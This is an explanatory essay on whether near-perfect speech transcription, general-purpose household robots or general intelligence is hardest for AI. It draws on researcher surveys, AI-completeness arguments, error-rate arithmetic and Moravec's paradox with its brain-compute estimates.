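# Speech recognition, household robots and general intelligence: which is hardest for AI?

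## What it means for one AI milestone to be harder than another

In 2016, machine-learning researchers expected AI to match people at folding laundry in about six years, transcribing accented speech with background noise in about eight, and proving theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in about forty-three (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*). AI's actual progress has not followed that order.

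Automatic speech recognition, or transcription, converts recorded or live speech into text. A general-purpose household robot would do most ordinary chores in a home it has not seen before, without a human operator; nobody has yet built one. General intelligence, as AI researchers often use the term, is the ability to do the full range of intellectual work people do. Which of these is hardest to achieve depends on how broadly each is defined and on what "harder" means.

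### What the three names cover

The easiest form of speech recognition is dictation by one speaker with a good microphone, a quiet room and an accent that is common in the training recordings. The hardest form must work for any speaker in any noise, including people with speech disorders and several people talking at once. The essay *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* distinguishes recognition that works for some people most of the time from recognition that works for everybody all of the time. It compares declaring human-level performance on one collection of telephone calls to approving a self-driving car after a sunny day in one town without traffic. Beaver (2022), in *Is AI at human parity yet?*, reports that automatic transcripts of video calls with colleagues ranged from very good to unusable, depending on the speaker, the terminology and the surroundings. Near-perfect speech recognition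 means the hardest form, though it cannot quite mean perfection, since human listeners also fail to understand some recordings. Researchers therefore often aim for human parity, an error rate equal to that of human transcribers on the same recordings.

For robots, the corresponding gap is between doing one chore in one room and doing most chores in an unfamiliar home. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reports that a DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with a 99.4% success rate and no human intervention. But as of February 2026, Rivière and Denain knew of no robot that could clean a kitchen, which they defined as loading a dishwasher, putting the clean things away and wiping the surfaces. Kitchens differ from one another much more than napkins do. *π0.5* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, likewise identifies new settings and new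 objects, rather than dexterity, as the biggest challenge.

Some trials fall between these two extremes. In September 2026 Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, published results from 30 homes that its robots had never entered before. The robots completed 56% of their attempts at tidying a living room, folding towels or making a bed, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Market Business News). Figure had already trained them on all three chores elsewhere. A general-purpose robot would need to do far more chores. It would also need testing in many homes, because results from one house may not hold in others. In *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulation of household assistance, one AI model passed 42.0% of its tasks in ten further homes, compared with the 60.3% expected from its results on the same tasks in the main test house.

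Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) differ most on whether it requires physical ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and deliberately leaves out motor skills and touch. It reserves the term "Replacement AI" for machines that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) attributes a similar view to Morris and colleagues, who proposed a scale of levels of AGI in 2023. In that view, physical ability makes a system more general but is not required for generality. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) is a borderline case. It compares machines with a sample of adults on ten cognitive faculties, but one of these, the production of outputs, includes motor movements as well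 as speech and text.

Broader definitions include physical work. "Physical AGI", as defined in *Physical AI* (2026), must act reliably in the physical world, across many domains, about as well as capable humans. The 2016 survey used the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Read literally, "every task" includes washing dishes. OpenAI's definition, one of many collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), refers to "most economically valuable work", and "most" leaves open whether a machine that cannot make a bed could qualify.

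The choice of definition matters because the broader one settles the answer in advance. If general intelligence covers all work, including physical work, then it includes housework, so it cannot arrive before the household robot, though the two could arrive together. In this sense, the conclusion that general intelligence is harder follows from the definition alone and requires no evidence about robots, brains or budgets. Either can come first only under the narrower definition, which covers just intellectual work, so the order is informative only in that case. A purely intellectual system might go on to design the robot within months, but we would have to observe that because it doesn't follow from the definition.

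Hendrycks and colleagues count speech recognition as a component of general intelligence, worth 4 points out of 100, and one of their sample tasks is to transcribe a TED talk. They gave GPT-5, a 2025 model, all 4 points. General intelligence in their sense therefore cannot come before ordinary transcription, but it could come before recognition of any speaker in any noise, if that demands more than a well-educated adult can do.

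People do not always notice which definition they are using. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked some researchers when machines would outdo people at all tasks and others when machines could take over all occupations. Those asked about occupations gave much later dates, though the two events look nearly the same. One explanation the survey team tentatively offers is that respondents thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".

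### Four meanings of "harder"

Someone who calls milestone A harder than milestone B may mean any of these:

1. A arrives later than B.
2. A takes more computation, data or research effort than B.
3. A logically requires B, so that nobody can have A without B. (Hence the term AI-complete, for a problem whose solution would require, or amount to, general intelligence.)
4. Experts judge A to be harder than B.

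Arrival is the easiest of these to observe, but a milestone that arrives earlier may not have needed less work, because more people may have worked on it. Suppose that transcription and housework would each take 1,000 researcher-years. With 200 people working on transcription and 20 on housework, transcription arrives after 5 years and housework after 50. If transcription instead takes 5,000 researcher-years and has 1,000 people working on it, it still arrives after 5 years, 45 years before housework, despite needing five times as much work. This model is crude, since doubling a team seldom halves the time.

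Funders tend to put money where early results look good, and a field may be small because people tried it, found it hard and left. So when fields have received unequal effort, a milestone's late arrival is weaker evidence that it takes a lot of work, but it is still evidence, and one has to ask why the effort was unequal.

AI researchers believe that when a milestone is reached depends on the inputs to research. In the later survey, Grace and colleagues asked them to imagine the previous decade with one of five inputs halved, such as funding, training data or researcher effort. On average, respondents thought that progress would have suffered substantially in every case, and most if computing costs had fallen only half as much. Their answers varied a great deal, and the survey team suspects that some respondents misread the question.

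The inputs to household robotics can change quickly. Figure has committed $3.5 billion of computing to training its robot model, and its data programme collects about 35 minutes of new recordings of human activity every second, as Wallstreetcn reports in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. Pretraining on those recordings raised the success rate in the 30 homes from 9% to 56%, with the chore-specific data held constant. *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* estimates that a high-quality recognizer of American English needs more than 5,000 hours of transcribed audio. Figure's programme collects that many hours of recordings in less than two and a half hours, though its recordings are not labelled audio, so the two amounts are not directly comparable. If a household robot arrived on this scale of spending, we would learn little about when it would have arrived on the budgets of 2016.

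Forecasters can try to separate whether a task is feasible from whether anyone wants to do it. In the later survey, a task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year, should it choose to. Feasibility under this definition doesn't depend on the final decision to build, but it may still depend on whether anyone collected the data in the preceding ten years.

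One milestone can also be harder than another because it logically requires the other. If housework required general intelligence, no amount of spending on robots could produce a household robot first. Such a claim needs an argument about what the task demands, and a single robot that did housework without general intelligence would refute it.

Expert judgment is better treated as evidence about arrival, cost or requirement than as a separate kind of difficulty, and it applies to the exact wording that the experts saw. The 2016 question on laundry was about a machine that folds as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee. Rivière and Denain allow the robot to be up to ten times slower than an average person, and by that standard they class basic folding as validated in the laboratory. They also report that robots from Physical Intelligence and Figure took about five times as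 long as a person to fold a towel, so whether laundry folding has arrived depends on how fast the robot must be.

### From single errors to whole sentences and whole chores

"Near-perfect" needs a number. For transcription the usual one is the word error rate (WER), which adds up the substituted words S, the deleted words D and the inserted words I, and divides by N, the number of words actually spoken:

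WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a speaker says the eight words "put the clean towels in the hall cupboard" and the machine writes "put clean towels in the whole cup board". The machine dropped the first "the" (D = 1), wrote "whole" for "hall" and "cup" for "cupboard" (S = 2), and added "board" (I = 1). The error rate is 4/8, or 50%, although most readers could guess what the speaker meant. Because insertions count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%.

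The formula counts all words equally, although some matter more than others. *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* gives the example "let's meet up Tuesday". Transcribing it as "let's meet up today" or "let's meet Tuesday" makes one error in four words, but only the first will make somebody miss the meeting. Beaver observes that an error rate of 1% can fail the user if the errors fall on critical words, while a rate of 15% may do no harm.

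Low error rates per word also allow a surprising number of spoiled sentences. If each word goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, then a sentence of n words comes out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. At a 5% word error rate a 20-word sentence is free of errors about 36% of the time; at 1%, about 82%. (Insertions mean that the word error rate is not strictly a probability per word, but at low rates the difference is small.)

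The same arithmetic applies to chores. A robot that succeeds at 95% of its steps completes a ten-step chore about 60% of the time. Ten steps is realistic. In *PAIR*, Pyo, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked people what they would have a household robot do and built 40 simulated tasks from the replies. Human operators who did the tasks by remote control needed 9.9 steps on average, with a range from 3 to 25.

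| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 28% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 78% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 90% | 88% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

In simulated trials, AI models often complete parts of a task without finishing all of it. In *When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), even top models reached 59% of the goals in long household tasks but finished only 16% of the tasks. The best planner tested in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues, 2026) did better, with 71.7% completion and 45.3% full success.

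Treating errors as independent is a simplification, and the true share of error-free sentences may be much higher or lower than it predicts. With 20-word sentences and a 5% word error rate, there is on average one error per sentence. The share of error-free sentences could then range from zero, if every sentence has exactly one error, to 95%, if all the errors fall in one sentence out of twenty. Real errors do cluster, mostly on particular speakers and places. Beaver cites measurements from 2021 in which commercial services averaged word error rates of 32 to 59% for non-native speakers. If a service had a 1% rate for nine speakers in ten and 41% for the tenth, its average would be 5% and about 74% of its sentences would be error-free, twice what independence predicts, but the tenth speaker would almost never get an error-free sentence.

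The steps of a chore are not independent, since a robot that fails to open the dishwasher cannot load it. The chance of finishing is therefore the product of each step's success rate given that the earlier steps went well, and a laboratory that tests every step from a tidy starting position may measure a different rate. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) argues that small failure rates compound less when a robot diagnoses a failure and changes its cause, such as the grasp point after an object slips. If a robot noticed every failure and its second try were as good as its first, a 95% success rate per step would become 99.75%, and the ten-step chore would succeed about 98% of the time. Some failures do not allow a second try, however, and Rivière and Denain note that timing makes errors in cooking unrecoverable.

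Without such recovery, lifting the ten-step chore from 60% to 95% means cutting failures tenfold, from one step in 20 to one in 200. Developers meet the common failures first, because these turn up often in ordinary recordings and ordinary kitchens. The remaining failures are rare and varied, and their rarity makes data on each kind scarce. In speech, these include failures on dialects. The 5,000 hours cover only one accent of one language, and *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* says it is infeasible to label enough audio for all the others. Running several recognizers together cuts errors by only 1 or 2%, by the essay's estimate, and takes two to eight times the computing. For robots, the rare cases include the nearly full dishwasher and the plate with dried food on it, which Rivière and Denain list among the problems still open. The last few percent can therefore take more work than everything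 before them, and a forecaster who extrapolates from the early gains will predict the milestone too early.

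## Whether perfect transcription or housework requires general intelligence

More work alone may not be enough to transcribe the last few percent of words correctly. According to an argument from the 1960s, a machine needs general intelligence to do this. If so, nobody could perfect transcription before achieving general intelligence. AI researchers have made a similar argument about housework.

### Speech that the sound does not settle

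The argument about transcription goes like this:

1. Some recordings fit two or more sequences of words equally well.
2. A perfect transcriber always writes the sequence that the speaker said.
3. Where the sound does not decide, context has to, and context can call for any piece of knowledge.
4. So a perfect transcriber has, and can apply, any piece of knowledge.
5. Whatever can do that has general intelligence.

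John Pierce of Bell Labs made an early version of this argument in 1969, concluding that general speech recognition would need intelligence and a knowledge of English comparable to a native speaker's. He was writing in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* entitled "Whither Speech Recognition?". In the letter's abstract, which IEEE (2021) reproduces, Pierce granted that the field had glamour and funds, but judged that general-purpose recognition "seems far away". He also quoted the psychologist William James: "much of what we think we hear is supplied from our memory". In Pierce's example, as Furui (古井, 2015) retells it in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, a native speaker on a noisy train easily follows a conversation that a foreigner fluent in English cannot. Pierce left open whether more limited kinds of voice control might be worth the cost.

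The letter led Bell Labs to stop its speech recognition research. Furui adds that the lab resumed it only some years later, when a researcher named Itakura arrived from the Japanese telephone company NTT.

But the train example supports only half of Pierce's conclusion. It shows that a transcriber needs to know the language well, but it doesn't support the claim about intelligence. The foreigner is presumably as intelligent as the native speaker and knows as much about the world, but lacks the long practice with English that teaches which words tend to follow which and how people slur them.

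Better examples are sentences that a listener with perfect English can still get wrong. In "Last January we rowed across Lake Inari", the verb could also be "rode", which sounds identical and is equally grammatical. Lake Inari is in northern Finland and has thick ice in January. People cross frozen lakes on snowmobiles and sledges, not in rowing boats, so the speaker almost certainly said "rode". If the lake were Lake Victoria, on the equator, the right transcription would be "rowed".

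A doctor might dictate that a patient with arthritis takes fifteen milligrams of methotrexate a week, just as a slamming door drowns out the end of the number. A listener would have to guess between "fifteen" and "fifty" unless they knew that weekly doses for arthritis seldom exceed 25 milligrams, in which case they would choose "fifteen".

Probability theory gives the rule for combining sound and context. For two candidate sequences A and B:

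P(A | sound) / P(B | sound) = [P(sound | A) / P(sound | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The first ratio on the right compares how well each candidate fits the sound. The second compares how likely each was before anyone heard the sound, and engineers estimate it with a language model, which gives the probability of a sequence of words. For "rode" and "rowed", the first ratio is 1, so the odds depend only on context. In the doctor example, suppose the audible part of the number fits "fifty" twice as well as "fifteen", but doctors prescribe fifteen milligrams 500 times as often as fifty. The odds are then 250 to 1 for "fifteen".

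Now suppose that the doctor misspoke and really did say "fifty". A well-informed transcriber will write "fifteen" because that is the sensible dose, and the more it knows about methotrexate, the more confident it will be in the wrong word. No amount of intelligence can recover the sound that the slamming door masked. Even general intelligence therefore can't achieve strictly perfect transcription, so "perfect" in the argument has to mean something weaker, namely always making the best guess that the recording and all relevant knowledge allow.

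Context matters in practice. The blog post *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* compares a recognizer's word error rate with the entropy of the language model, which measures in bits how unpredictable the next word is. Each extra bit multiplied the odds of an error by roughly the same factor, and recognition of unpredictable speech was poor even when the speaker was careful and the acoustics were good. But the language models included bigram and trigram models, which look back only one or two words, so a machine seems able to benefit a good deal from context without understanding it.

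Speech researchers in the early 1990s disagreed about how far that would go. Levinson, in *Speech Recognition Technology*, describes a colloquium at which most of those who spoke up thought the best systems made only ten times as many errors as humans, and expected the systems that closed the gap to look much like existing ones. Levinson disagreed and compared the field to astronomy before Newton, which predicted the positions of the planets by adding more and more epicycles. Once astronomers could compute the forces, they could derive the positions from them. Levinson argued that a machine that extracted the meaning of a message would likewise get the words as a by-product, while one that aimed at the words might stall far short of human performance. Statistical methods that did not try to understand speech went on to do much better than this analogy suggests, though it may still hold for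 sentences like the one about Lake Inari.

### What a perfect transcriber could be made to do

The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete", for problems as hard as general intelligence itself, in the 1980s, according to Alex_Altair and Costanza R, in *AI-Complete*, who add that people usually use it just to convey that a problem is very hard. The model was "NP-complete", from the theory of computation. A problem in the class NP is NP-complete if a program can quickly translate every other problem in the class into it, so that a fast method for one would be a fast method for all. ("Quickly" means in polynomial time: the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.)

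Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, carries the idea over to AI. He starts with a "human oracle", an imaginary function that returns the answer people would give to any input. One version has every mental ability that any human being has, and another gives the average person's answer. A problem is AI-complete if it meets two conditions:

- The human oracle can solve it.
- A polynomial-time algorithm can convert any other problem that the oracle can solve into it.

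The Turing test, in which a machine must pass for human in conversation, requires general intelligence almost by definition, because the examiner can ask the machine anything.

Yampolskiy then shows that speech understanding is AI-complete by reducing question answering to it. Text-to-speech software reads a written question aloud to a machine that understands speech, and the machine answers it. The proof does not cover transcription, because a transcriber that hears "What is the capital of Mongolia?" correctly writes down the question instead of answering it. An abstract from Bell Labs, *Implications of an Early Experiment in Speech Understanding* (1989), also distinguishes transcription from understanding, but calls transcription "arguably impossible" without some ability to understand the message.

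There is a roundabout way to get answers out of a transcriber, and it makes the best case for the original argument. Record somebody saying: "When the morning's headline is true we go to work by boat, and when it is false we go on horseback. On Monday the headline was '8,051 is a prime number', so we rode to work." The verb has to be "rode" and not "rowed", because 8,051 is 83 times 97. A transcriber that never got such a sentence wrong, whatever the headline, would be a machine for answering yes-or-no questions. One could even make it spell out longer answers, at five questions to the letter. Perfect transcription would then be what Yampolskiy calls AI-hard, meaning at least as hard as an AI-complete problem. It would not be AI-complete, because some recordings call for knowledge that no human being has. (He puts computer programming in the AI-hard class for the same sort of reason.)

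No human typist would pass this test. Most would write one verb or the other without stopping to factor 8,051, and nobody would think them bad typists. A machine could therefore match human accuracy without passing it. Suppose that one word in 2,000 of ordinary speech depends on knowledge the machine lacks, and that it guesses right half the time. Those words would add one error in 4,000 words, or 0.025 percentage points, to its word error rate. The true frequency might be higher, especially in medicine or law, but it has to be measured, because an argument that context can require such knowledge doesn't show how often it does.

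*What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?* also questions whether an ability inside a narrow machine is useful outside it. A program that translates difficult mathematics books superbly might in some sense understand the mathematics, but nobody could ask it a question, and it couldn't prove a theorem or suggest a new one. The essay concludes that no narrowly scoped problem can be AI-complete. The headline trick partly answers this objection by giving access to what the transcriber knows, but it is extremely slow and depends on perfect accuracy with sentences that nobody says. A developer who trains on ordinary recordings has little reason to pursue that accuracy.

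Transcribing clear speech does not require general intelligence. Some of the automatic transcripts that Beaver saw were very good, yet a program that only transcribes cannot plan a holiday or check a proof. The hardest recordings could still require it, but people struggle with those too. To match human transcribers on them, a machine needs roughly as much knowledge of the subject as the transcribers have, and a typist transcribing a physics lecture may know very little physics.

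### Coffee in a stranger's kitchen

The best-known argument of this type about housework comes from Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, who doubted in an interview published in 2007 that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. He has also been more enthusiastic about the idea. Computerworld reports that he would like to design such a robot, and Assembly Magazine that he recommended the project to a 15-year-old inventor. J. Storrs Hall turned the remark into a test at a workshop in 2009, and Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) published the rules in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*.

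The robot starts at the front door of a house whose owner has no connection with the robot's builders. It must knock or ring, explain itself, find the kitchen, find the coffee and the equipment, make the coffee to the householder's taste, and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. Adams and colleagues regard this task as the equivalent of the Turing test for a general intelligence with a body, because nobody could afford to program in advance the movements for every coffee maker, cup and cupboard. A practical robot would almost certainly have to learn from examples and reason by analogy, and it would have to discover for itself which problems needed solving.

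Hall's own account, in Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, makes it clearer that the argument is about cost. He concedes that engineers could program most of the skills by hand, but points out that building a coffee maker into the robot would be much cheaper. A hand-programmed robot might therefore pass without general intelligence, and Hall claims only that nobody would pay for it. He made this argument in 2009, long before companies such as Figure committed billions of dollars of computing to a single robot model.

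Laboratory coffee tasks tend to leave out what makes the test interesting. In one task from *RobotAgentBench* (2026), the cup and the beans are already at the machine. The robot has to place the cup, pour in the beans, put down the bag, operate the machine and take the cup away. This takes dexterity, but the robot doesn't have to talk to a stranger or search a cupboard.

As with the headlines, an order to a household robot can depend on a hard question. A householder might say, "Milk only if 8,051 is prime", and a robot that obeyed every such order correctly would have to be able to answer any yes-or-no question. But a child who didn't understand the order could still make good coffee. Adams and colleagues say that most ten-year-olds can make coffee reliably, and that a week's practice in a variety of homes would prepare them for nearly any kitchen. Hendrycks and colleagues set general intelligence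 at the level of a well-educated adult, which a ten-year-old does not reach, so making coffee in unfamiliar houses cannot require general intelligence in their sense. Most other chores probably don't require it either, since many adults with intellectual disabilities keep house, and some clean for a living.

*The Future of Computational Linguistics* (Church and Liberman, 2021) quotes the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun asking why no machine can navigate the world as well as a cat. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) describes animals as general within a range of tasks that may be smaller than the human one. Cats do no algebra, so moving deftly through a cluttered room cannot depend on abstract reasoning. Evolution may explain why it comes so easily to them. Cats do not do housework, though, so they are evidence only about movement. Much of housework requires knowing what things are for and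 what their owners want done with them.

Rare cases show this best. Over a year, a household robot will come across things like a hearing aid wrapped in a tissue on the bedside table, or a jar of grey sludge that is either dirty water or sourdough starter. As in the Lake Inari example, the recording fits two descriptions, and the robot can choose between them only if it knows how people live. Unlike a transcriber, it can usually ask. But its mistakes do more harm than one wrong verb in a transcript of thousands of words. An owner may well return a robot that throws away one hearing aid in a year of otherwise faultless tidying.

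So housework needs common sense, perhaps a lot of it, but there is no good argument that it needs everything an educated adult can do. The fact that a ten-year-old can do housework shows only that it doesn't require adult-level general intelligence. A ten-year-old's perception, language and judgment may still be close to an adult's, and an engineer can't learn how to build the abilities needed to make coffee just from knowing that children have them.

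### From general intelligence to household robots

If general intelligence came first, in the narrow sense that covers only intellectual work, household robots would not necessarily follow soon. Yampolskiy (2020) defines a general intelligence as an agent that can learn anything another agent can learn. Such an agent could learn housework by definition, but the definition does not specify how soon it would do so.

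In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, argued for building systems that people could teach to do any of the thousands of jobs that humans do, and for measuring progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can perform acceptably. His sample of jobs, which Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces, includes computer programmer, dishwasher, and maid and housekeeping cleaner. If a single learning system can master all of these, optimists have a reason to expect household robots soon after AI programmers. Hall's reasoning about coffee supports the same conclusion, since he expected a robot with general learning skills to learn any similar chore.

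General intelligence could help household robots by planning their tasks, and existing models already do some of this. In *Being-0* (2025), a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, plans the steps for a humanoid robot in a laboratory. When the cup is in the coffee machine, the model's output states that there is no coffee in it yet and that the next step is to choose a drink on the display. A language model can also learn much of the common sense about hearing aids and sourdough from text. A general intelligence could do the robotics research itself, including inventing better learning methods, writing simulators and working out why a grasp failed.

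Sceptics doubt that intellectual ability carries over to physical work so readily. According to the essay on oracles, learning to translate, however well, would probably help only a tiny bit with robotics. LeCun, again quoted by Church and Liberman, said that deep learning is worthwhile only where people can collect enough data and label it properly, and that this holds for relatively few applications. Knowing that a button must be pressed does not enable a robot to press it, and *Being-0* itself combines its planner with a set of separate movement skills.

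Touch is particularly difficult for household robots. A video of a person washing up shows where the fingers go, but not how hard they press or when a wet plate begins to slip. To learn that, a robot needs hands with sensors, which have to be built. Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely, helps to separate the physical problems from the need for general intelligence, because the operator supplies the intelligence. If the robot still cannot do a task, the cause is mostly its hands, its sensors or the controls. Success would not show that general intelligence was all the robot lacked, because the operator also supplies a lifetime of motor skill.

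How much a general intelligence would speed up progress depends on how much of the remaining work is thinking. Suppose a household robot is ten years away, with six years of design and analysis followed by four years of building hardware and running trials. If AI does the thinking 100 times faster, the total falls to 4.06 years. Infinitely fast thinking would save only about three more weeks. To save more time, the AI would have to shorten the physical work, either by replacing trials with simulation or by learning more from each trial. Optimists can cite the ten-year-old, who needs only a week of practice in kitchens. Sceptics can reply that the child already has nearly 50,000 waking hours of experience, much of it spent handling things.

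Safety testing is harder to shorten. If serious accidents happen at random, robots must run for a total of about three million hours without one to show with 95% confidence that they occur less than once in a million hours. That would take one robot running continuously about 340 years, and a thousand robots about four months. A very capable AI might persuade a regulator to accept simulated hours in place of some of the real ones. Otherwise, finishing in four months would require building a thousand robots and finding a thousand households willing to use them before they are proven safe.

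## Moravec's paradox, its explanations and its critics

Moravec's paradox is the observation that reasoning has been easier to automate than perception and movement. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. So the fact that a ten-year-old can do housework, while hardly any adult can prove a publishable theorem, doesn't mean that machines will manage housework first.

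Moravec was generalizing from two decades of disappointment with robots. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recounts that by 1965 computers could prove theorems in logic and geometry and solve calculus problems, about as well as first-year college students. In the early 1970s, laboratories at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and arms to their computers. The best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. Carnegie Mellon later built desk-sized machines that played grandmaster-level chess if someone typed in the moves, but the best device roboticists could offer for moving the pieces was complex and unreliable.

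Marvin Minsky, who had worked on a block-building robot at MIT with Seymour Papert, reached the same view. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, part of *The Society of Mind* (1986), he wrote that everyday problems are much more complicated than the puzzles and games that adults consider hard. Even the rule that a builder should not take blocks out of the tower it is building, which people regard as common sense, needed thought. He thought this was surprising because "we're least aware of what our minds do best".

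Rodney Brooks, another roboticist, blamed early AI researchers for equating intelligence with whatever highly educated male scientists found challenging, such as chess and symbolic integration, and leaving out what a four-year-old does effortlessly, such as telling a coffee cup from a chair. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in *The Language Instinct* (1994) that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". He expected machines to threaten the jobs of stock analysts and petrochemical engineers, and gardeners, receptionists and cooks to keep theirs for decades.

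Moravec's claim is narrower than Pinker's slogan, which covers every kind of problem. It compares reasoning with perception and movement, though Moravec also counted common sense as hard for computers. In 1991 he estimated that ordinary computers were a million times better than people at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess and theorem proving, and a million times worse at perception, movement and common sense. A medical program of the time might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles.

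Moravec's paradox does not imply that general intelligence will arrive before a household robot, because general intelligence needs common sense as well as theorem proving. In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), Moravec expected robots that can do most simple chores to come first, and humanlike reasoning to arrive several generations of robots later.

### Evolution and the retina

Moravec explained the paradox by evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors had to see and move to survive, and natural selection kept improving the parts of the brain that do this. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. In his view, people do it badly and mistake their clumsiness for the difficulty of the task. For example, the mathematician William Shanks spent several years calculating π by hand and published 707 digits in 1873, but every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a computer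 produced more than a billion digits as part of a test that lasted a few months.

Moravec also tried to measure how much computing the old skills require. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it unusually well and engineers had written programs that did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, set out the calculation:

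1. The retina has about a million output fibres, and each reports edges or movement in one patch of the image about ten times a second. That makes 10 million detections per second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
3. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina.
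4. Matching the whole brain therefore takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

If this is roughly right, early robots' computers were far too slow to match human vision. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, reports that AI researchers' computers stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. Computing became much cheaper, but spending per machine fell just as fast, from $10 million for a supercomputer to $10,000 for a workstation. At 1 MIPS, a computer needs almost 17 minutes to do what a retina does in one second, while playing checkers takes far less computation.

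The step from retina to brain is the least reliable. Moravec (2004) explains in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that in *Mind Children* he scaled up by the number of neurons, which gave 10^13 operations per second, and that he later switched to volume, which gave 10^14. His 1998 paper puts the neurons at 100 billion in the brain and 100 million in the retina, a ratio of only 1,000, which lowers the estimate to 10^12. The volume ratio is also imprecise. A retina one centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, the upper limit he gives, would be 30,000 times smaller than the brain, not 100,000.

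In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), by Hanson and others, Anders Sandberg objected to the choice of the retina itself, because it is flat, regular and highly optimized, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He used the signals passing between groups of neurons in the cortex to estimate 10^16 operations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec agreed that the retina was not typical and said that his estimate might be too high or too low. But he defended scaling by volume, arguing that evolution can build two small neurons or one twice the size with the same material and energy.

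Moravec thought that chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction independently, and if Deep Blue had needed ten times the speed, a third might have seemed just as plausible.

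The economist Robin Hanson questioned whether computing power was the real limit on AI. He observed that progress had followed hardware in fields including chess, image analysis and voice recognition, but that many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they seemed limited by computing power. Those researchers had instead chosen problems that seemed limited by knowledge. Moravec answered that human intuition needs both, "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge", but he still believed that hardware determined the pace of progress.

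Hanson's question has become more important as computers have caught up. In *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to match the brain. Erdil estimates in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024) that the brain does between 10^14 and 10^16 operations per second, similar to a single H100, a chip that AI companies buy in large numbers. Yet no chip has made a general-purpose household robot possible. If these estimates are roughly right, processing speed is not the main thing household robots lack.

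### What evolution could have passed on

Ege Erdil revises the evolutionary explanation in an essay for the research group Epoch AI. Moravec wrote in 1988 that a billion years of experience are encoded in the sensory and motor parts of the brain. Erdil argues that the genome is too small to store that experience. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and storing their strengths at one byte each would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters and so carries two bits, which makes 750 megabytes, though Erdil gives 400. On either figure, the brain's connections would take up more than 100,000 times as much space as the genome.

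So the genome can specify the brain's general layout, its learning methods and some basic instincts, but most of the connections must be learned during life. Moravec had also noted in his 1998 paper that an insect's genome is large enough to specify the wiring of its hundred thousand neurons, while a human genome is far too small to do so for 100 billion.

The argument has a gap, because a short program can produce a large structure if the structure is regular. A foal walks within hours of birth, before it can have learned much by practice. Evolution may therefore have passed on more motor skill than a comparison of megabytes suggests, if the skill can be encoded compactly.

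If most of the brain's ability comes from learning, one can compare a human life with the training of an AI model. At 10^14 to 10^16 operations per second, the brain performs 10^23 to 10^25 operations in thirty years, which is roughly a billion seconds. Erdil judged that the leading AI systems of 2024 already used at least this much computing, and far more data than a person takes in. He concluded that the brain must have better learning algorithms where people still outperformed these systems.

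Erdil expects evolution to have produced these better algorithms for skills that are both old and valuable for survival and reproduction, such as perception and movement. Reasoning is too new. Communication is old, but for most of its history an animal gained little by being good at it when others of its species were bad at it. Erdil admits that a skill's age alone does not guarantee a better algorithm, because evolution might have found the best design early and had nothing left to improve.

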